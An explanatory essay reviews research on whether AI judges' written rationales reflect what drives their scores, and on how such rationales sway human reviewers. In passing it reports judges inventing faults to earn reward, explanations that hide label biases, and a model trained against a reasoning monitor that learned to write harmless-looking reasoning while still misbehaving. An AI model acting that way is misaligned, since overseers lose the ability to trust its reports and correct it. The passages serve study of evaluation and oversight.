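Editing a judge's rationale may not show whether the rationale affected the score. Suppose a judge writes "The second citation does not exist" and gives a 4. A researcher deletes the sentence and has the judge score the answer again. If the score rises to 6, the sentence probably mattered. If it stays at 4, the sentence may have had no effect, or the judge may have detected the false citation again, since the answer is still in the prompt. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem in arithmetic, where a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They add that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer can change just because the input is strange.

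### A test with hidden, true and false labels

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested judges' verdicts and explanations together. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each compared two summaries of a document 1,000 times. In most of the experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

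The researchers kept the texts fixed and varied the labels that named their source, either a language model or an older program that copies sentences from the document. There were five conditions:

- Hidden: no labels.
- True: the correct labels. (Where one model had written both summaries, the second label was false even here.)
- Swapped: the same labels the wrong way round.
- Meaningless: official-looking badges with no information about quality.
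- Revealed: swapped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

A judge that relies only on the texts should give the same verdicts in every condition, so $P(s \mid x,c)$ should equal $P(s \mid x)$. Tapwal and colleagues treat this consistency as necessary but not sufficient for trustworthy explanations, since a judge could ignore every label and still misreport what it detected in the texts.

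They tested three prompts. In the ordinary prompt, they asked the judge for a verdict and a short explanation. In the criterion-guided prompt, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. With the evidence-first prompt, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and could not change the notes later. It then scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes, and the totals determined the verdict.

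In two further experiments, the researchers padded one summary with repetition or rewrote it in a more confident tone without changing its content. The table gives the range across the five judges, in percent. "Moved" is the rise in the share of verdicts favoring the altered summary, and "echoed" is the share of explanations whose language matched the alteration.

| Measure | Ordinary | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
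|---|---|---|---|
| Ties with labels hidden | 0 | 71–84 | 82–94 |
| Verdicts changed after true labels revealed | 76–85 | 76–82 | 5–22 |
| Verdicts moved by padding | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed padding | 30–55 | 48–70 | 15–26 |
| Verdicts moved by confident tone | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed confident tone | 48–67 | 50–70 | 18–26 |

The criterion-guided judges were the most easily swayed by padding and tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a list of criteria gives a judge more ways to reward superficial features, so that it credits padding as "detail" and confidence as "precision". Yet conciseness was one of the four criteria, so padding should have counted against a response. The order of the output may partly explain this. The paper describes these judges as writing notes before deciding, but in the prompt it prints, the verdict comes first and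 the explanation second.

The evidence-first judges looked much steadier, partly because they called most pairs a tie, which was usually correct here. But a judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict, and it would be useless for choosing between a good summary and a bad one. The experiment would be more convincing with pairs that clearly differ in quality, where the judge has to pick the better text despite the label.

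The verdicts that changed after the reveal are also hard to interpret. Under the ordinary prompt, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with true labels and in all 1,000 with swapped labels, yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the researchers replaced the swapped labels with the true ones. If these figures come from the same pairs, most of its revisions went against the verdict it gave when it had the true labels from the start. Mistral may have changed its verdicts in response to the correction itself rather than to the true labels. None of the five conditions separated these explanations by asking the judge to reconsider without correcting the labels.

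Tapwal and colleagues also found that explanations changed heavily even when the verdict stayed the same. They calculated the change from the cosine similarity of the two texts:

$$\delta=\frac{1-\text{cosine similarity}}{2}$$

Identical texts score 0, unrelated texts about 0.5 and opposite ones 1. The average change was between 0.75 and 0.81 for every judge. This is suspiciously high, because it would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries were closer to opposite than to unrelated. The paper also defines the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, and the figure may be that share instead. Some rewording is harmless, since a judge can praise a summary's accuracy in many ways.

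A better sign of influence is a shift in the explanations toward what people would expect of the labeled source. By a similar text comparison, when the verdict had not changed, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25–35% of Llama's fitted the labels, compared with 10% or less for the other three judges. Meaningless badges affected Mistral and Llama about as much as real labels did.

The study covers only one task, gives no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. It is good evidence that labels, padding and tone can influence both the judgments and the explanations of small judge models. The exact percentages deserve less weight, and larger models may behave differently.

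### Fixing the evidence and checking the reasons

The easiest remedy is to remove irrelevant information, such as an author's name or a date, before the text goes to the judge, so it cannot affect the score. Padding and tone are harder to remove because they are part of the text.

Making the judge quote its evidence before scoring prevents it from choosing a score first and looking for evidence afterwards. But the judge can still favor one answer when it chooses what to quote. A judge that favors the first summary could quote that summary's best sentence and the second summary's worst, then give scores that match those quotations. Every quotation would be genuine, so a reader would have to go back to both summaries to notice what was missing.

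Another approach is to train the judge to give reasons that survive a check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, using a judge that lists the faults in a mathematical proof and gives it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the judge according to how close its score $s'$ was to an expert's score $s$:

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

They noticed that the judge could earn the full reward for a bad proof by giving it the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. They therefore had experts rate the judge's analyses and trained a second checker on those ratings. The checker assesses whether each fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. Its own rating, $R_{\text{meta}}$, multiplies the first reward:

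$$R=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the judge formats its reply as instructed. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0. A judge that also gives it 0 but invents the fault now earns 1 × 0 = 0. A judge that finds a real fatal error but gives the proof 0.5 earns at most 0.5, and probably less, because such an error does not justify so high a score.

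On proofs that Shao and colleagues had set aside for validation, the average quality of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. This matters for the debate about track records because a user who compared only the accuracy of the judge's two versions would not have known that one gave better-founded reasons. But the second checker supplied both the quality ratings and the reward, so the judge may partly have learned to satisfy that checker. Fresh ratings by experts would be stronger evidence.

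Checking a stated fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without people. The judge analyzed each proof many times, and the checker examined every analysis that reported a fault. A proof received a low score only if enough analyses gave that score and most of the checks on each confirmed the faults it reported. If the checks confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received full marks. The labels agreed well with experts in quality checks. This method needs written analyses because a score alone doesn't include a fault to check.

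Shao and colleagues describe the improvement as one in faithfulness, but in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms the checker tests whether the written reasons support the score. It can establish that line 7 of a proof divides by zero and that this error deserves a 0, but not whether the judge gave the 0 because of that error or because the proof was unusually short.

Developers can also ask for reasons in a form that is easier to verify. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-C1*, trained a judge of generated images to break a request into yes-or-no questions and score the image by the share answered "yes". For "two blue balls beside a red cube", it might ask whether there are two balls, whether they are blue, whether the cube is red and whether the balls are beside it. An image with only the cube's color wrong would score 0.75. Liu and colleagues argue that a judge trained only on right-or-wrong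 verdicts can succeed through visual shortcuts, because it has a good chance of being right without understanding the image. Their judge averaged 68.4% on a benchmark of visual checking, compared with 67.2% for one trained in the same two stages to give a single right-or-wrong verdict with an explanation. The gain is small, but a person can check each answer by looking at the image.

A model that checks rationales can also make mistakes. *C2-Faith* (2026) planted errors at known points in written reasoning and deleted some steps, then tested whether models could detect an error, locate it and notice the missing steps. The ranking of the models changed with the task, so a developer cannot assume that one good checker will catch every kind of fault. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that adding a plausible explanation shifted models' judgments of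 an answer about an image, although the image, question and answer stayed the same. Ordinary explanations shifted them about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. A checker may be vulnerable to the same effect because it regularly reads plausible explanations.

Training against a checker can also hide the problem it was meant to solve. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor classified as harmless. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. A judge trained to satisfy a checker could similarly learn which reasons pass and still favor long answers. Developers would still need to vary answer length and check whether the scores change.

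### People misreport their reasons too

Defenders of written rationales can point out that human examiners would fail many of these tests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all said it hadn't mattered when the researchers asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused a choice, so they infer a likely cause from their ideas about why people usually choose things. Wilson later co-wrote the jam study, in which giving reasons changed people's choices.

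This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject automated judges for unfaithful reasons but accept human examiners without question, though it does not make either kind of reason more faithful. In practice, one automated judge may grade millions of answers, so a hidden preference affects all of them in the same direction, while the quirks of many human examiners partly cancel out. But an automated judge is easier to test for such preferences, because a developer can give it the same essay under a hundred different names, and a human examiner would remember the essay.

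A better defense of written reasons is that readers can check many of them against the answer without knowing what caused the verdict, as they can with the text that LatentRM writes. A teacher or publisher can then still do much of what they want a rationale for, such as finding an invented citation, correcting a wrong date or showing that the judge misread a sentence.

If the written reasons did not produce the score, fixing the fault they describe may not raise it, so a student who follows the feedback could get the same mark again. Checking that a reason is true also doesn't reveal influences that the judge leaves out. A student can appeal a false criticism by showing, for example, that her essay did quote its source correctly. But if the judge favors essays with an "educated" author label, every criticism it makes of her essay may be accurate, and she would have no way of knowing that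 it had overlooked the same faults in someone else's.

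## How written reasons affect the trust of people who read them

In experiments, written reasons often make people more likely to accept a judge's verdict, whether it is right or wrong. Reasons best help readers decide whether to accept a verdict when they point to a fault that the reader can check.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a feeling, which researchers measure by asking people how much they trust a system or how confident they are. Reliance is the act of accepting a verdict, and it is appropriate when readers accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how some people over-rely on a system and overlook its errors, while others ignore its correct recommendations. In the paper's experiments, how much people said they trusted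 or liked a system did not predict how well they decided with its help.

Wrong AI advice can make people more confident as well as less accurate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and let them decline to answer. People with access to the advice almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without it, yet their confidence was nearly double. Rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the advice less, but they still declined far less often than people without it. The experiments did not compare advice with and without reasons, so they don't show what effect the reasons have.

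Reasons could increase reliance without improving decisions. Suppose a judge gives 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, of which 80 are right. Readers who reject a verdict make the opposite decision, so they decide correctly when they reject a wrong one. Without reasons, readers accept 90% of the right verdicts and 50% of the wrong ones. With reasons, they accept 97% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones.

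| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 77.6 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| All verdicts accepted | 82 | 93.6 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 81.6 |

Reliance rises from 82 verdicts to about 94, while accuracy falls from 82% to 81.6%. In a survey, the readers might well say that they liked the reasons and trusted the judge more.

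If $a$ is the share of verdicts that are right, $p$ the share of right verdicts that readers accept and $q$ the share of wrong ones they accept, then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,p+(1-a)(1-q)$$

Reasons improve accuracy only if $a$ times the rise in $p$ is greater than $(1-a)$ times the rise in $q$. If the judge is right 80% of the time, $p$ has to rise by more than a quarter as much as $q$. Here $q$ rises by 30 points, so $p$ would have to rise by more than 7.5 points. It rises by 7, so the reasons don't improve accuracy.

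If the judge were right 90% of the time, reasons would raise the same readers' accuracy from 86% to 89.3%, but only by persuading them to defer to a good judge. A published track record might do that as well, and readers who accepted every verdict without reading the reasons would be right 90% of the time. The readers' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, measured by the gap between $p$ and $q$, falls from 40 points to 17 however accurate the judge is.

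### The MIT Solve experiment

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) compared verdicts with and without explanations in a field experiment, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, describes the design in detail. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, an organization within the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social entrepreneurs. Its staff usually reject about half of all applications in a first screening. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to a 2024 competition on health equity.

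The 228 screeners included 72 experts, who were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were community screeners, mostly business students at the University of Washington, along with participants in a leadership program for low-income students and recent graduates. The two groups made a total of 3,002 decisions to pass or reject a proposal.

GPT-4 judged each proposal against five criteria, with a separate prompt for each criterion. MIT Solve's staff regarded three as objective: whether the project had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the competition's question and whether it used technology. They regarded the other two as subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

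For each criterion, GPT-4 reasoned in writing, produced a rationale of about 200 words and then estimated the chance that the proposal met the criterion. The researchers counted any estimate below 75% as a fail, and a single fail led to a recommendation to reject the proposal. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 proposals.

The researchers compared three conditions, in which screeners received no recommendation, a pass or fail recommendation on each criterion, or the same recommendations with GPT-4's reasons. Each person worked in two of the conditions, in random order, with a timer that counted down two and a half minutes per proposal. In every condition, screeners could read the full application and an AI-written summary, so even the "human-only" group had some help from AI.

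Screeners agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of decisions when they had no recommendation, 73% when they had a bare one and 75% when they also had reasons. By this measure the reasons hardly mattered. But their effect depended on what GPT-4 had recommended. The table, calculated from the earlier version's results, gives the percentage of decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation:

| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Bare recommendation | With reasons |
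|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| Reject on an objective criterion | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Reject on a subjective criterion | 24 | 44 | 56 |

When GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal, or rejecting it on an objective criterion, written reasons made no significant difference to screeners' decisions. When it recommended rejecting a proposal on a subjective criterion, the reasons made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to reject it. Experts were no more resistant than students. Screeners who worked alone passed most of the proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting on subjective criteria, and some said in interviews that people tend to give a proposal the benefit of the doubt when they see no clear reason to reject it. GPT-4's paragraph may have given screeners such a reason.

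Following a recommendation more often is a mistake only if the recommendation is wrong. To check the recommendations, the researchers had experts evaluate all the proposals. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the consultancy Okoone, reports that the panel had four members. A recommendation therefore counted as right if it matched the panel's view, which is a reasonable standard but doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded.

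In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the paper's co-authors, described the effect of wrong recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal that the experts rated highly, screeners who saw only the recommendation overruled it about 80% of the time. Those who also saw reasons overruled it 40% of the time. In the terms of the invented example, $q$ rose from 20% to 60% for these proposals. Ayoubi gave no matching figure for right recommendations. The closest evidence is in the table above, where agreement with GPT-4's recommendations to pass was 88% with or without reasons.

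The fall from 80% to 40% probably comes from only a few proposals. Across all 28 proposals that GPT-4 recommended rejecting, reasons raised agreement with GPT-4 from about 60% to 65%. If reasons had no effect when GPT-4 was right to reject and a 40-point effect when it was wrong, it was wrong about only three or four of the 28. About 21 people screened each proposal in each condition, so the effect may well be real for those proposals. But three or four health projects are too few to show how strongly reasons mislead people in general.

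The versions of the paper differ on how explained recommendations compare with no AI at all. According to the 2025 abstract, screeners did better with AI recommendations, explained or not, than without them. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version, in which only bare recommendations improved decisions. In every version, explained recommendations led to no better decisions than bare ones.

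According to Okoone, reading the written reasons led screeners to advance fewer weak proposals but reject substantially more good ones. This tradeoff is bad for a competition looking for unusual ideas, but it might be good for a publisher screening medical answers, where approving a dangerous answer does more harm than sending a sound one back for review.

### Why the reasons persuaded people

Lane and colleagues found that screeners followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were more persuasive and consistent across the five criteria. Consistency is weak evidence that the reasons are correct, because the same model wrote all five rationales about the same proposal. If it got the project wrong, the same error could appear in all five, and a screener might take it for five separate findings.

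In the newer version that Wright quotes, the researchers conclude that the reasons worked by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". Mouse-click records give this some support but also complicate it. When GPT-4 gave reasons for rejecting a proposal on an objective criterion, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule GPT-4. A roughly 2.7-fold increase in clicks was associated with 33% higher odds of passing the proposal.

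People who looked closely may have found that GPT-4's reasons did not hold up, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for grounds to overrule it. The researchers did not assign anyone to investigate more thoroughly, so the clicks don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show whether the people who overruled GPT-4 were right to.

The short time allowed and the use of GPT-4 limit how far the result extends. Participants had two and a half minutes for an application, five recommendations and perhaps 1,000 words of reasons, so they couldn't check much. A teacher with an afternoon to settle an appeal could check more. GPT-4 is also old. A current model might make fewer wrong recommendations, but it might write more convincing reasons for the wrong ones that remain.

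### Sources, contradictions and opposing arguments

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. The model's answers varied in whether they included an explanation, whether the explanation contradicted itself and whether they linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when these included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

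Readers can doubt a judgment that contradicts itself even if they have no outside knowledge. If a judge praises an essay for quoting its source accurately and then deducts two points for misquotation, a teacher knows to look again. But a rationale can be consistent and still wrong, as the MIT Solve result suggests. Checking for contradictions will also become less useful if newer models contradict themselves less often without being right more often.

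A developer can also have the judge argue both sides. Si and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, where crowd workers judged whether factual claims were true. People who read a language model's explanations worked faster than those who used search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Showing people arguments from the model both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but they still did not do significantly better than people who used search results.

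Opposing arguments can make readers more cautious without showing them which side is right. Suppose they lower acceptance of wrong verdicts in the invented example from 80% to 60%, but also lower acceptance of right ones from 97% to 90%. Readers then accept 72 right verdicts and reject 8 wrong ones, making 80 correct decisions, compared with 81.6 when they read only one side. Presenting both sides seems best suited to verdicts that experts disagree about, such as those on the Thai bar essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section, because a single confident paragraph would hide a real dispute.

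### Critiques that helped people find faults

The best evidence for written reasons comes from experiments in which people used critiques to look for mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained models to criticize short summaries that answered questions about a text. People who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The critiques also helped them find flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead readers.

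McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They had people insert bugs into code and describe them, then used these examples to train a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these while catching about as many real bugs as the model did alone. This is good evidence that readers can accept true criticisms and reject false ones, which the MIT Solve screeners often failed to do.

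These early results come from models that are now far behind the best. In some of the newer evidence on critiques, such as the revision test for the EnGRICH judges, the readers are models, not people. Finding more faults also does not guarantee better decisions, because a reviewer who finds three flaws in each of two summaries still has to decide which set is worse.

An economic experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) offers more direct support. It tested explanations of an AI's predictions. In one part, people knew something relevant that the AI did not, and explanations that complemented this knowledge made their decisions more accurate, yet people undervalued them. The reasons an automated judge gives could also be useful but undervalued. Suppose the judge marks a proof 5 out of 7 because the student skipped a step, but the teacher had told the class to skip it. The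 teacher can tell from the judge's reason that the mark is wrong, but could not tell this from the score alone.

In the main part of Chan's study, people acted as lenders using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized borrowers who were women or not white, people were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. But when their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

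Written reasons can show a reader that even a profitable recommendation rests on grounds the reader finds unacceptable, but only if they include those grounds. A language model's rationale may leave them out, as happened in faithfulness tests that used author and date labels. Some people with a stake in a verdict may also prefer not to know how the judge reached it.

### When a reader can use a reason

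These results may differ largely because some stated faults are easier for readers to check than others. A programmer can run the code to see whether a reported bug exists, and someone reviewing a summary can compare a disputed sentence with the original text. But readers have nothing to look up when GPT-4 writes that a proposal is not good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. Whether a proposal met that standard was one of the two subjective criteria at MIT Solve, where reasons increased agreement with GPT-4.

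Checking a reason also has to be easier than doing the task again. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. Checking them was as hard as doing the reading comprehension task directly, and people simply accepted the AI's decision. In the article, researcher Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

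In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes for which a simulated AI suggested an exit. Explanations reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions in hard mazes, but not in easy ones, where people could quickly find the exit themselves. An automated judge's statement that "the quotation in paragraph 3 is not in the source" is like an explanation in a hard maze, because a reader can check it in a minute but would need much longer to grade the essay. A statement that "the argument lacks depth" saves no work, since the reader has to assess the entire argument to confirm it.

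The type of task also matters in other experiments with people. Language models' explanations gave the best results on verbal logic problems, where readers can follow the argument. On visual reasoning problems, the explanations raised people's confidence without improving their accuracy, and made it harder for them to recover from the AI's errors.

Even an easily checked rationale is more useful for catching false alarms than missed faults. If a judge fails an answer about ibuprofen because "it does not mention stomach bleeding", a reader can search the answer for a mention of bleeding. If the judge passes it because "it covers the main risks and cites reliable studies", the rationale does not narrow the search, so the reader has to think of a risk that might be missing and look up every cited study. A company worried mainly about bad answers getting through should therefore not expect much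 protection from having employees read favorable rationales.

Time and incentives determine whether people check written reasons at all. Marcoccia and colleagues improved people's answers by rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes. Reviewers whose employer counts only how many verdicts they process have an incentive to skip checking, and they can cite a fluent paragraph if a decision turns out badly.

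### Making people judge first

People whose verdicts are used to test an automated judge should record them before they see the judge's score or reasons. In the MIT Solve figures, screeners who worked without recommendations agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time, while those who could read its recommendations and reasons agreed 75% of the time. A developer who tested GPT-4 against the second group's verdicts would have overstated its agreement with independent human judgment by 21 points.

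This error would weaken the case for a bare score as much as the case for written reasons. A judge's track record justifies trust only if the people who supplied the correct answers were independent of the judge. The bare recommendations raised agreement by 19 points, so showing only the score would not solve the problem.

Having reviewers judge before they see the AI's view is harder to recommend for everyday review. Several MIT Solve screeners suggested it, and Lane and colleagues expected that it might encourage critical thinking but take more time and effort. Fogliato and colleagues tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Radiologists who recorded a provisional finding first did not take longer, but they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

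The practice therefore reduces reliance in general but does not necessarily make it more appropriate. If a judge is right 95% of the time, people who stick to their first opinion may make more mistakes than people who defer to the judge. The practice makes more sense when the reviewer knows the subject well or the judge has no record on similar cases. A school could also use it on a sample of essays to find out how often its teachers disagree with the judge when they haven't read its reasons.

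### Quotations and displayed uncertainty

A judge can make its reasons easier to check by quoting the passage that each one depends on. A program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the text, which catches some invented faults. The reader can go straight to the passage and decide whether the criticism is fair. The finding by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues about sources supports this indirectly, because it concerns links to outside pages rather than quotations from the text under review.

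The reader should see each quotation in context, because "The drug is safe" might come from a sentence that continues "for most adults who do not have ulcers". Quotations also cannot show what is missing from a text, so the judge could name the missing item and list the places where a reader would expect to find it.

Reviewers should also learn how certain the judge is. In the MIT Solve experiment, a criterion counted as a fail whether its estimated chance of being met was 74% or 10%. According to Okoone, the researchers' suggestions for future systems include disclosing uncertainty based on a fixed threshold, giving reasons for both accepting and rejecting a proposal, and explicitly inviting disagreement.

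Writing a rationale narrows the spread of a judge's probabilities, so developers should measure the judge's uncertainty by running it several times. If it picks answer A in 11 of 20 attempts, readers should see that split alongside a rationale, because any one of the 11 rationales for A could look decisive on its own. Repeated attempts do not reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

A developer can test whether any of these changes work by giving reviewers some verdicts known to be wrong. Okoone recommends this kind of test and points out that a high rate of agreement with the AI could come from an accurate model, excessive trust or both. Suppose reviewers see 200 verdicts, 40 of them wrong, and accept 150 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones. They have caught only a quarter of the errors, even though their overall acceptance rate is 90%. The developer can then show the same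 verdicts without reasons to a similar group. If that group catches 20 of the errors and still accepts 150 of the right verdicts, the reasons are making the review worse.
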